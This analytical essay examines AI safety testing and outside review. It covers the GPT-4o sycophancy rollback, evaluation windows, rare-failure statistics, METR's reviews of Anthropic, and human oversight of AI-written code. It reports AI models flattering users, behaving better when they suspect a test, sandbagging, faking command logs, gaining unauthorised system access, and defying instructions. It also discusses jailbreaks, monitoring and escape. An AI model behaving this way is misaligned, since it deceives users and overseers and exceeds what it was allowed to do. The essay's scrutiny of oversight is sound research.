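In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, a model people used through ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes AI sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had felt before the launch that something was off, but the company launched the update anyway because its measurements looked good.

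OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published on 29 April, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and mentions that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Most of the detail comes from *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published three days later.

### A launch against the testers' doubts

OpenAI trains these updates with several reward signals, including ones for correct answers, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

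Changes to a model can each pass testing separately but fail together. Suppose, hypothetically, that a frank reply scores 1.0 for quality and 0.2 for pleasing the user, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the total score is quality plus 0.4 times the score for pleasing the user, the frank reply wins by 1.08 to 0.96. A change that raises the weight from 0.4 to 0.5 leaves the frank reply ahead, by 1.10 to 1.05. Two such changes together raise the weight to 0.6, and the flattering reply wins by 1.14 to 1.12.

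OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch. The offline tests, which run on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. In a trial with a small number of real users, people seemed to like the new model. But such trials count thumbs-up ratings among their measures, and the update had trained the model to earn those ratings, so the trial was a weaker check than it looked. This is another common cause, because whatever made users' approval a poor guide in training also made it a poor guide in the trial.

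After talking with the model, some of the expert testers were more worried about its changed tone and style than about sycophancy itself, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and its published guidelines for model behaviour explicitly discouraged it, but OpenAI had no release test for it.

OpenAI says it had to choose between withholding the update because of subjective impressions and launching it because its metrics were good. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call". It does not say how often testers also doubt harmless updates, which matters for judging the decision. If, for example, one update in ten is bad, and testers voice unease about 80% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones, their unease raises the chance that an update is bad from 10% to about 23%. That may not justify cancelling a launch,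 but it would justify spending a few days writing a test for whatever bothered them.

Neither account mentions a deadline, so the episode is better evidence of how a company weighs an awkward warning than of how haste affects testing.

OpenAI reversed the update within days. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, early use had made the problem clear, and that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

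### Whether the new rules held

OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, hallucination or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes run an early trial with volunteers, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

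There is little public evidence on whether OpenAI kept to this, partly because outsiders seldom hear about the models a company holds back. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the most encouraging case. OpenAI paused limited internal use of a model after seeing unwanted behaviour that its evaluations had missed, and wrote new evaluations before restoring access. But in that case staff had seen the model misbehave. There is no equally clear public example of the harder case, in which the numbers are good and experienced testers are merely uneasy.

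OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 in June 2026 as a preview for a small group of partners, which looks a little like the promised early trial. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the US government had asked for the limited preview. The 2025 rules also concern launches, so they would not obviously have applied to the ExploitGym run that OpenAI's on-call staff allowed to continue in June 2026.

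### How long outside testers get

About two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* compares six months of testing for GPT-4 with days for o3 and attributes the change to commercial rivalry. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that one tester called the change "reckless".

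The trend is probably real, but the comparison is loose. A list by miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, draws on companies' and testers' own documents (an AI did the research, with human spot checks). OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before launch but did not say how long each had access. For o3, its documentation gives 15 days of METR's work, while METR says three weeks. METR had also had only six days with an earlier model, o1-preview, in September 2024, so short access was not new. The list gives these periods for later models:

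| Release | Outside tester | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A one-week window |
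| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and all the 2026 periods in the table are much shorter. Companies' own staff may have had these models for much longer. The table also omits testers whose access time is not public, so it may not be representative.

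A short testing window limits which tests evaluators can run, as well as how many. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, adapt existing ones or rerun failed tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time.

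Besides causing delay, a longer testing window can mean that evaluators test something different from what the company releases, because a model may change a good deal over 20 business days. The UK institute had a similar problem with GPT-5.5. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, a general way around the model's safeguards, in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI did give METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published (METR, 2026).

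Governments may now get more time to test models than anyone else outside the companies. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers offer the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. It gives the government no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but objected to the government "picking the customers", teiss reports. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the White House finalised the framework in August as a way to test models' hacking abilities. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) points out that the White House had not released the text by mid-October, so it was still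 unclear which models the framework covers. Thirty days is about as long as the European standard, but a month of hacking tests would not have revealed GPT-4o's sycophancy.

### What more testing buys

Longer testing helps most directly with rare failures. If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each trial, *n* independent trials all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same formula that applies to reading random samples of what a grader receives.

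| Probability of failure per trial | Missed in 300 trials | Missed in 3,000 trials | Missed in 30,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | almost never | almost never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 5% | almost never |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 74% | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 97% | 74% |

A 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once takes about 3/*p* trials, where *p* is the probability of the failure in each trial. A failure that is ten times rarer therefore needs ten times as many trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact figure for a 1-in-10,000 failure as 29,956 trials.

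Conversely, after *n* trials with no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Running 3,000 trials without a failure therefore rules out rates above roughly 1 in 1,000. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had only one conversation a week, a failure that occurred in 1 in 1,000 conversations would still happen 500,000 times a week.

These figures are optimistic because test prompts tend to resemble one another. Testers often write many variations on one idea, and a model that handles the first will probably handle the rest. Kaur applies a standard statistical correction for this. With 25 variations on each idea and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, the effective number of trials falls by a factor of 3.4, from 30,000 to about 8,800. The chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 failure then rises from 5% to about 41%. The correction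 is approximate, but any positive correlation makes a miss more likely.

Agents that keep trying also make testing harder. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps. Testers start the agent at each step ten times, and it fails every time. Under the paper's assumptions, if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results give 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps the steps it has already passed, the same results support that limit for only ten attempts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were closer to the second case, because they left one another notes on a message board.

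A tester also has to recognise a failure when it appears. Let *s* be the probability of recognising it. The chance of missing it in every trial is then (1 − *ps*)^*n*, which equals 1 when *s* is zero, however large *n* is. This fits GPT-4o better than the simple formula does. Its sycophancy was common enough to be obvious within days of launch, so *p* was not small, but the offline tests did not score it. Another month of the same tests would have produced another month of good results. Extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to investigate the testers' unease. (A model that suspects a test may also behave better during it, which lowers *p* exactly where people are looking.)

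### How much automation can replace

OpenAI responded to the 2025 reports by pointing to its automated testing. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automated testing has since grown a great deal. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which is more searching than any human team could do with an extra month. It planned to continue the search after release.

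Researchers have also found ways to learn more from each trial. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to make an unsafe version of a model, sample its answers, and reweight them by how likely the original model is to give them. With 500 samples, the method can estimate a harmful-output rate of around 1 in 10,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues measure how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful answer, even if the answer they see is harmless, and extrapolate from the ten riskiest prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk.

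So the companies' reply is convincing for a failure that someone has already described and a program can recognise, but much weaker for any other. Both statistical methods need a named behaviour to measure, and Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as real use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains how a forecast can go wrong when the sample contains no case of a rare kind of failure. If such cases make up 1 in 100,000 uses, a sample of 1,000 will contain none 99% of the time, while a million real uses will include about ten.

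A better test can provide more evidence than a larger one. Kaur describes a testing campaign that would expose 90% of unsafe models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. One clean result from it would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark for a 1-in-1,000 harm. But someone has to design the campaign and check it against a model known to be unsafe, and short access periods leave too little time for this work. In the GPT-4o review, only people talking to the model picked up the problem.

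### Faults that nobody can take back

OpenAI could recover from the GPT-4o mistake because users could see the fault, the model ran on servers the company controlled, and the previous version was still available. But restoring the old model did not undo anything users had already done on the new one's advice. OpenAI's July 2026 account describes a smaller case in which one of its models posted a research result publicly against instructions. By the time the company closed the post, other people were already using the result.

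Monitoring after release gives a company a second chance only if it can still reverse the damage. Suppose a fault has a 1-in-10,000 chance of appearing in each trial and will eventually appear in use. Running 3,000 trials before release would miss it 74% of the time. If staff then notice and reverse 95% of such faults before they do lasting harm, the chance of lasting harm from this fault is 0.74 × 0.05, or about 4%. If the first serious failure is irreversible, the same tests leave a 74% chance of lasting harm. An ASI's escape from human control would be irreversible, since the ASI could copy itself elsewhere or prevent anyone from restoring an earlier version.

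A record of quick rollbacks is therefore poor evidence that a company tests enough for a release it can't reverse. The record could even do harm if managers conclude from it that they can safely launch despite doubts, as NASA's managers did from the shuttle's safe returns.

More trials alone won't close the gap. Kaur calculates how much evidence a decision needs from how much worse one possible mistake is than the other. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and harm rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 start out equally likely. It would then take 92,097 trials without harm to favour the lower rate. The requirement grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two harms, so making an unsafe release a million times as bad as a delay only triples the number of trials. The rarity of catastrophes is a bigger obstacle. If the highest acceptable chance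 of catastrophe is one in a billion per use, showing with 95% confidence that a model meets that limit would take about three billion independent trials without a catastrophe, and no trial could safely let a real one happen. Software engineers met this limit long before modern AI. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* says that the reliability required of critical software is often near or beyond what the state of the art can achieve.

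OpenAI now recommends combining tests with limited use, close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. This is sensible for faults that first appear in a mild form. It offers less protection against a system that behaves well until it can do irreversible harm, which might be possible even in limited internal use. The 2025 rule about blocking launches on qualitative signals would matter far more for such a system than it does for a chatbot's personality, because the company could not launch first and find out afterwards whether its testers had been right.

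## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report: what outside checking can establish

In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's case that misaligned models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR's best guess was that the company was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An outside review is meant to inform people other than the company, which is the main audience for its own tests. The review's usefulness depends on what the reviewers may see, how long they have, who pays them and what they may publish.

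### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August and covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and a model it calls Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk as low, a less favourable rating than it gave itself in February.

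The argument distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which affects a model's conduct generally, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations. Anthropic makes eight claims:

1. Its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do damage unnoticed.
2. The expected harm from misalignment it already knows about is low.
3. Severe, pervasive misalignment that it has missed is very unlikely.
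4. The expected harm from severe, context-dependent misalignment that it has missed is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to limit catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to limit catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment that it has missed.
7. It has considered the possible threats well enough.
8. The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low.

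A catastrophe of this kind requires a misaligned model that can do damage unnoticed and get past the safeguards. The claims therefore work somewhat like the AND gates in ASI-PATH, where blocking one condition is enough to prevent the catastrophe. But Anthropic is least confident in its safeguards in the worst case, which is pervasive, undetected misalignment. In that case, the argument depends mostly on the models' limited covert capabilities and on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely.

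Anthropic gives four grounds for that last claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, the particular training these models had, and tests of their alignment. It thinks each ground makes hidden, pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". This reasoning is sound if the grounds are independent. If the chance starts at 20% and each ground divides the odds by three, four independent grounds bring it down to 0.3%. If all four depend on the same fact, it falls only to about 8%. The grounds probably overlap to some extent. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test will do well in the alignment tests, and if earlier models did the same, part of the company's experience with them is misleading too.

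The claim about safeguards also covers threats as different as diffuse sandbagging and irreversible harm. In diffuse sandbagging, a model does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks, such as safety research, so that no single result looks suspicious. Some of Anthropic's internal monitoring is asynchronous, meaning it examines records after the model has acted. This could catch sabotage spread over many tasks but would be too late to prevent an irreversible act. To prevent one, the company needs measures that block actions beforehand, such as sandboxes and reviews of proposed code.

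Anthropic concedes some of the weak points when it lists the report's limitations. It says that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it thinks, and that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

### Why METR agreed and was still not satisfied

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". They attribute the low risk more to the models' limited capabilities than to safeguards or alignment training.

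That kind of reassurance goes out of date as models improve. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, which were already too few and too easy to put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tested. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on trends across earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic.

 

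After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, with no way of finding out. Readers can learn from the review which way to correct their estimate, but not by how much, because they can't see the examples.

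The public version also contains signs of gaps. Mowshowitz's critical reading, *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its bioweapon filters. Both cases weaken the claims about safeguards, though neither is evidence of misalignment.

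Jurkovic and colleagues also lacked confidence that the methods used would detect a higher risk, so a "low" rating is limited evidence that the risk is low. Suppose there is an 80% chance beforehand that the risk is low, and that a company would rate it low 95% of the time if it is low and 70% of the time if it is high. A "low" rating then raises the chance only to 84%.

In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict on the part of Anthropic's February report about automated research. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because later evidence, including its own evaluations, indicated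 that the model could not do the research in question. So outside reviewers can find errors in a company's reasoning even when they accept its conclusion, and those errors matter more for the next model, which may be able to do that research.

### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

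A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's own measurement for Mythos 5.2, which comes closer to the effect on behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears to have shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The two percentages for Mythos 5.2 come from different tests and measure different things, so they don't conflict.

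Neither figure reveals how much worse the model would behave if it suspected nothing. Let *p* be the rate of misbehaviour when the model does not suspect a test, *q* the share of trials in which it does, and *h* the share of misbehaviour that the suspicion suppresses. Testers then see misbehaviour at the rate

*p* × (1 − *q* × *h*)

The table uses the institute's 96% for *q* and an invented *p* of 1 in 100:

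| Share of misbehaviour suppressed (*h*) | Rate that testers see | Chance that 1,000 trials all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | almost none |
| 0.5 | 0.52% | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.14% | 26% |
| 1 | 0.04% | 67% |

Awareness does no damage to the test if suspicion suppresses none of the behaviour being tested for, but if it suppresses all of it, 1,000 trials give only about as much evidence as 40. Anthropic's published guidance for Claude asks it to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being observed, which means aiming for an *h* of zero. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Evaluators could estimate this by giving a model the same task in versions that look more and less like a test, though a model that suspects a test 96% of the time leaves them few unsuspecting cases to compare.

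The direction is uncertain because suspicion could also make a model behave worse. A model that believes its targets are simulated may attack systems it would otherwise leave alone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet.

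### Access, time, pay and redactions

METR's request for transcripts improved Anthropic's own checking before METR had read any of them, because it led staff to the fourth of those cases. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, and the fourth incident was in it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found nothing else as serious.

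METR has described the terms of its investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 in unusual detail. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days on site. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first warnings in May. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice to resolve questions about the data and fill gaps in it. The investigators had taken "PHASEONE", a term on the agents' message board, for a phase of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

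Even with more time, three people could not have read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, which were extremely long. METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The transcripts were also not entirely trustworthy, because in about 7% of those METR evaluated, agents had made it look as if they had run a different command from the real one, though only on a small scale.

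METR took no fee from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning in its private report, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty. METR also admits that its staff knew they might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

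METR's access at Anthropic has varied between reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company provided unredacted drafts, written answers and interviews with staff. In March 2026, METR (2026) saw five passages that were left out of the public version of a report on Opus 4.6 and received answers to more than two dozen questions. For a September evaluation of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked unpaid and had access to the model for ten business days. METR had the least information for its review of the August misalignment argument.

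| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could use | Company's control over the text | Effect on the published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, August | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts | Could redact non-public information | Fewer raw quotations; important redactions noted |
| Mythos 5.1, September | The model, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview | Could review and edit | METR approved the final text |
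| Misalignment argument, October | The internal risk report | Could redact or veto | No redactions; minor changes |
| AI research speed-up, November | A private risk report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

Anthropic announced broader terms on 15 October, five days before the misalignment review appeared, so the terms were not a reply to the review. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic promised METR access like an employee's and said that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Although Anthropic can still require redactions, Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*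 that it cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions.

The November assessment shows that this remaining power matters. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That reason deserves some weight, because publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the danger. METR was able to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They still have to trust METR's reading of the missing evidence, even though METR says much of it has several plausible interpretations.

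Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that readers should have to trust evaluators' honesty but not their judgement on hard scientific questions. Published evidence also helps other companies copy what works and lets outsiders tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. She thinks the OpenAI investigation came fairly close to this standard, and that a careful reader can interpret it about as well as she can. The November assessment is much further from the standard.

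Gyges (2026), a harsher critic, doubts in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can be a check on Anthropic at all. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

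METR's published criticism is the best evidence in its defence. It called Anthropic's February evidence inadequate and its August report far from adequate, and the terms of the second review let Anthropic block publication. An evaluator that simply said what the company wanted would be unlikely to publish such criticism. But the public sees only the reviews that companies don't veto, so a series of unredacted critical reviews cannot establish that companies never use a veto. In any case, Gyges is right about METR's authority. In the earlier formula, METR can raise *n*, the chance that someone notices a flaw, but it has no direct control over *t*, the chance that someone then stops the work.

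### From invited reviews to audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes more regular outside checking, in which auditors would use secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. The paper defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. It recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

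*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes an Illinois law as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI may already beat top experts at virtually all tasks by then.

Cotra thinks talk of verification is premature. Companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to prove or disprove, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. An auditor can establish whether a company followed its published safety framework, but not whether following it was enough. Cotra would rather investigators produced new evidence, as scientists do. Verifying claims and producing new evidence are compatible, and METR's pilot, reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), is a step towards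 both. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which assessed the agents they use internally. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

Older industries provide better evidence on whether audits reduce harm. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly assigned some factories to a system in which the researchers chose the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the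 factories reduced their pollution. The experiment tested these changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most.

Government inspections can also reduce harm. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) found that injuries at workplaces California's safety agency had picked at random for inspection fell by 9.4% compared with similar workplaces it had not inspected. Those inspectors could impose fines, which METR cannot.

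Some of the worst audit failures involved auditors who depended on the client. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts while earning more from Enron for consulting than for auditing. In September 2018, the German firm TÜV SÜD certified a mining dam at Brumadinho, Brazil, as stable. It collapsed four months later and killed 270 people. One of the engineers who signed the certificate told police he had felt pressure from Vale, the dam's owner.

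An AI law that lets developers choose and pay their auditors would repeat the arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat. The law could fairly easily copy the practice of assigning auditors and paying them centrally. Repeating the auditors' measurements would be harder, because no instrument measures misalignment the way a probe measures emissions in a chimney. Auditors could still repeat some checks on how people do the work: whether monitors covered every run, whether the company handed over all the transcripts, and whether an alert led anyone to pause. Anthropic's missing transcripts suggest that such checks would find problems.

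## Human review when AI does the research: Google DeepMind in 2026

Outside reviewers can learn little from a company whose own staff have lost track of what their systems are doing. Keeping track is getting harder because AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and runs some of the experiments, while the people who check the results have no more time than before. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab also reported no significant speed-up in its overall progress.

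### What the three figures measure

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* concludes that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and that AI is taking over some parts of the work while people remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) gives the numbers behind these findings.

The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share of new code written by AI across Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and then to 75%. Google says human developers review this code.

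The 88% figure is the share of changes where a person had to help. A developer who asks for 200 lines and twice corrects the AI's approach has steered the change, even if AI wrote every line, so both figures can be high at once. But the 88% doesn't measure how closely anyone checked the work. The developer might correct an agent's plan and never read the finished code, and a colleague might carefully read one of the 12% of changes that AI made without help.

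The third measure is the lab's internal index of model capability. If AI were speeding up research, the index should climb more steeply over time, but it rose at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more computing power and organisational investment. The index reflects the whole research process, so by itself it can't separate AI's contribution from that of other factors.

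Google's figures show why AI's growing part in research need not mean that full automation is on its way. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) points out that some observers take it as evidence of just that. In an invented example, coding takes 30 of the 100 days needed to develop a model, and AI makes it three times as fast. The project still takes 80 days, because everything else, including the training runs, takes as long as before. Overall progress is only a quarter faster, but reviewers receive three times as much code per day while the coding lasts. A lab can therefore have a serious review problem long before its research accelerates much.

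### Self-improvement as "a major factor"

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in making its models more capable, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also credited it for the faster launch schedule, with four Gemini 4 models released between 13 October and 18 November. He stressed that people would keep oversight of the process and did not claim that it runs by itself.

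This can be reconciled with the October finding, although it sounds like a reversal. In these accounts, self-improvement includes AI helping researchers to design, train and debug the next model. That help could be a major factor in steady progress if other sources of progress had slowed. The four models also make different trade-offs between speed and depth, so four releases within five weeks are not the same as four advances in capability.

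The index is better evidence about the period up to October because it is a measurement, but it can't show what happened in the six weeks afterwards. Google also had reasons to like both messages, since slow acceleration reassures readers of a safety report and fast improvement attracts customers.

### Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also put AI's share of their new code at 75% or more. Anthropic has published an estimate that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, and that AI at least collaborated on more than 90%.

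Anthropic's 26% and Google's 12% measure different things, so they don't show that Anthropic has automated twice as much. Anthropic's figure is the share of work that Claude leads, while Google's is the share of code changes that needed no human help. When Claude leads a task, a person still supervises, corrects its course and approves the output, so Google could count the same task among its other 88%.

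The clearest contrast with Anthropic is in overall speed, which METR estimated had about doubled there. This may reflect a real difference between the labs or only a difference in how their speed was measured.

OpenAI publishes how productive its contributors are, how fast they run experiments, and how often people must intervene in tasks of various lengths. Bodkin and colleagues object that none of these measures at either company covers whether staff understand the work, and that neither company has proposed a level at which it would slow down. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes that he barely looks at raw code any more and that human researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of work done by models.

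### When output outgrows the reviewers

If the amount of work grows faster than reviewers' time, either each change gets less attention or a queue builds up. In an invented example, a team has ten reviewers who each spend six hours a week on review, or 3,600 minutes in all. They receive 120 changes a week, so each change gets 30 minutes. One change in 20 has a serious flaw, and a reviewer who spends *m* minutes on it finds the flaw with probability 1 − e^(−*m*/15), which is 86% for 30 minutes. If AI doubles the output to 240 changes a week and the team reviews them all in the same total time, each change gets 15 minutes and the probability falls to 63%.

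| Policy | Flaws missed per week | Growth of the queue per week |
|---|---|---|
| Before the doubling | 0.8 | 0 |
| Spend 15 minutes on every change | 4.4 | 0 |
| Spend 30 minutes on half, and hold the rest | 0.8 | 120 changes |
| Spend 30 minutes on half, and accept the rest unread | 6.8 | 0 |
| Spend 45 minutes on the 60 riskiest changes and 5 on the others | 2.6 | 0 |

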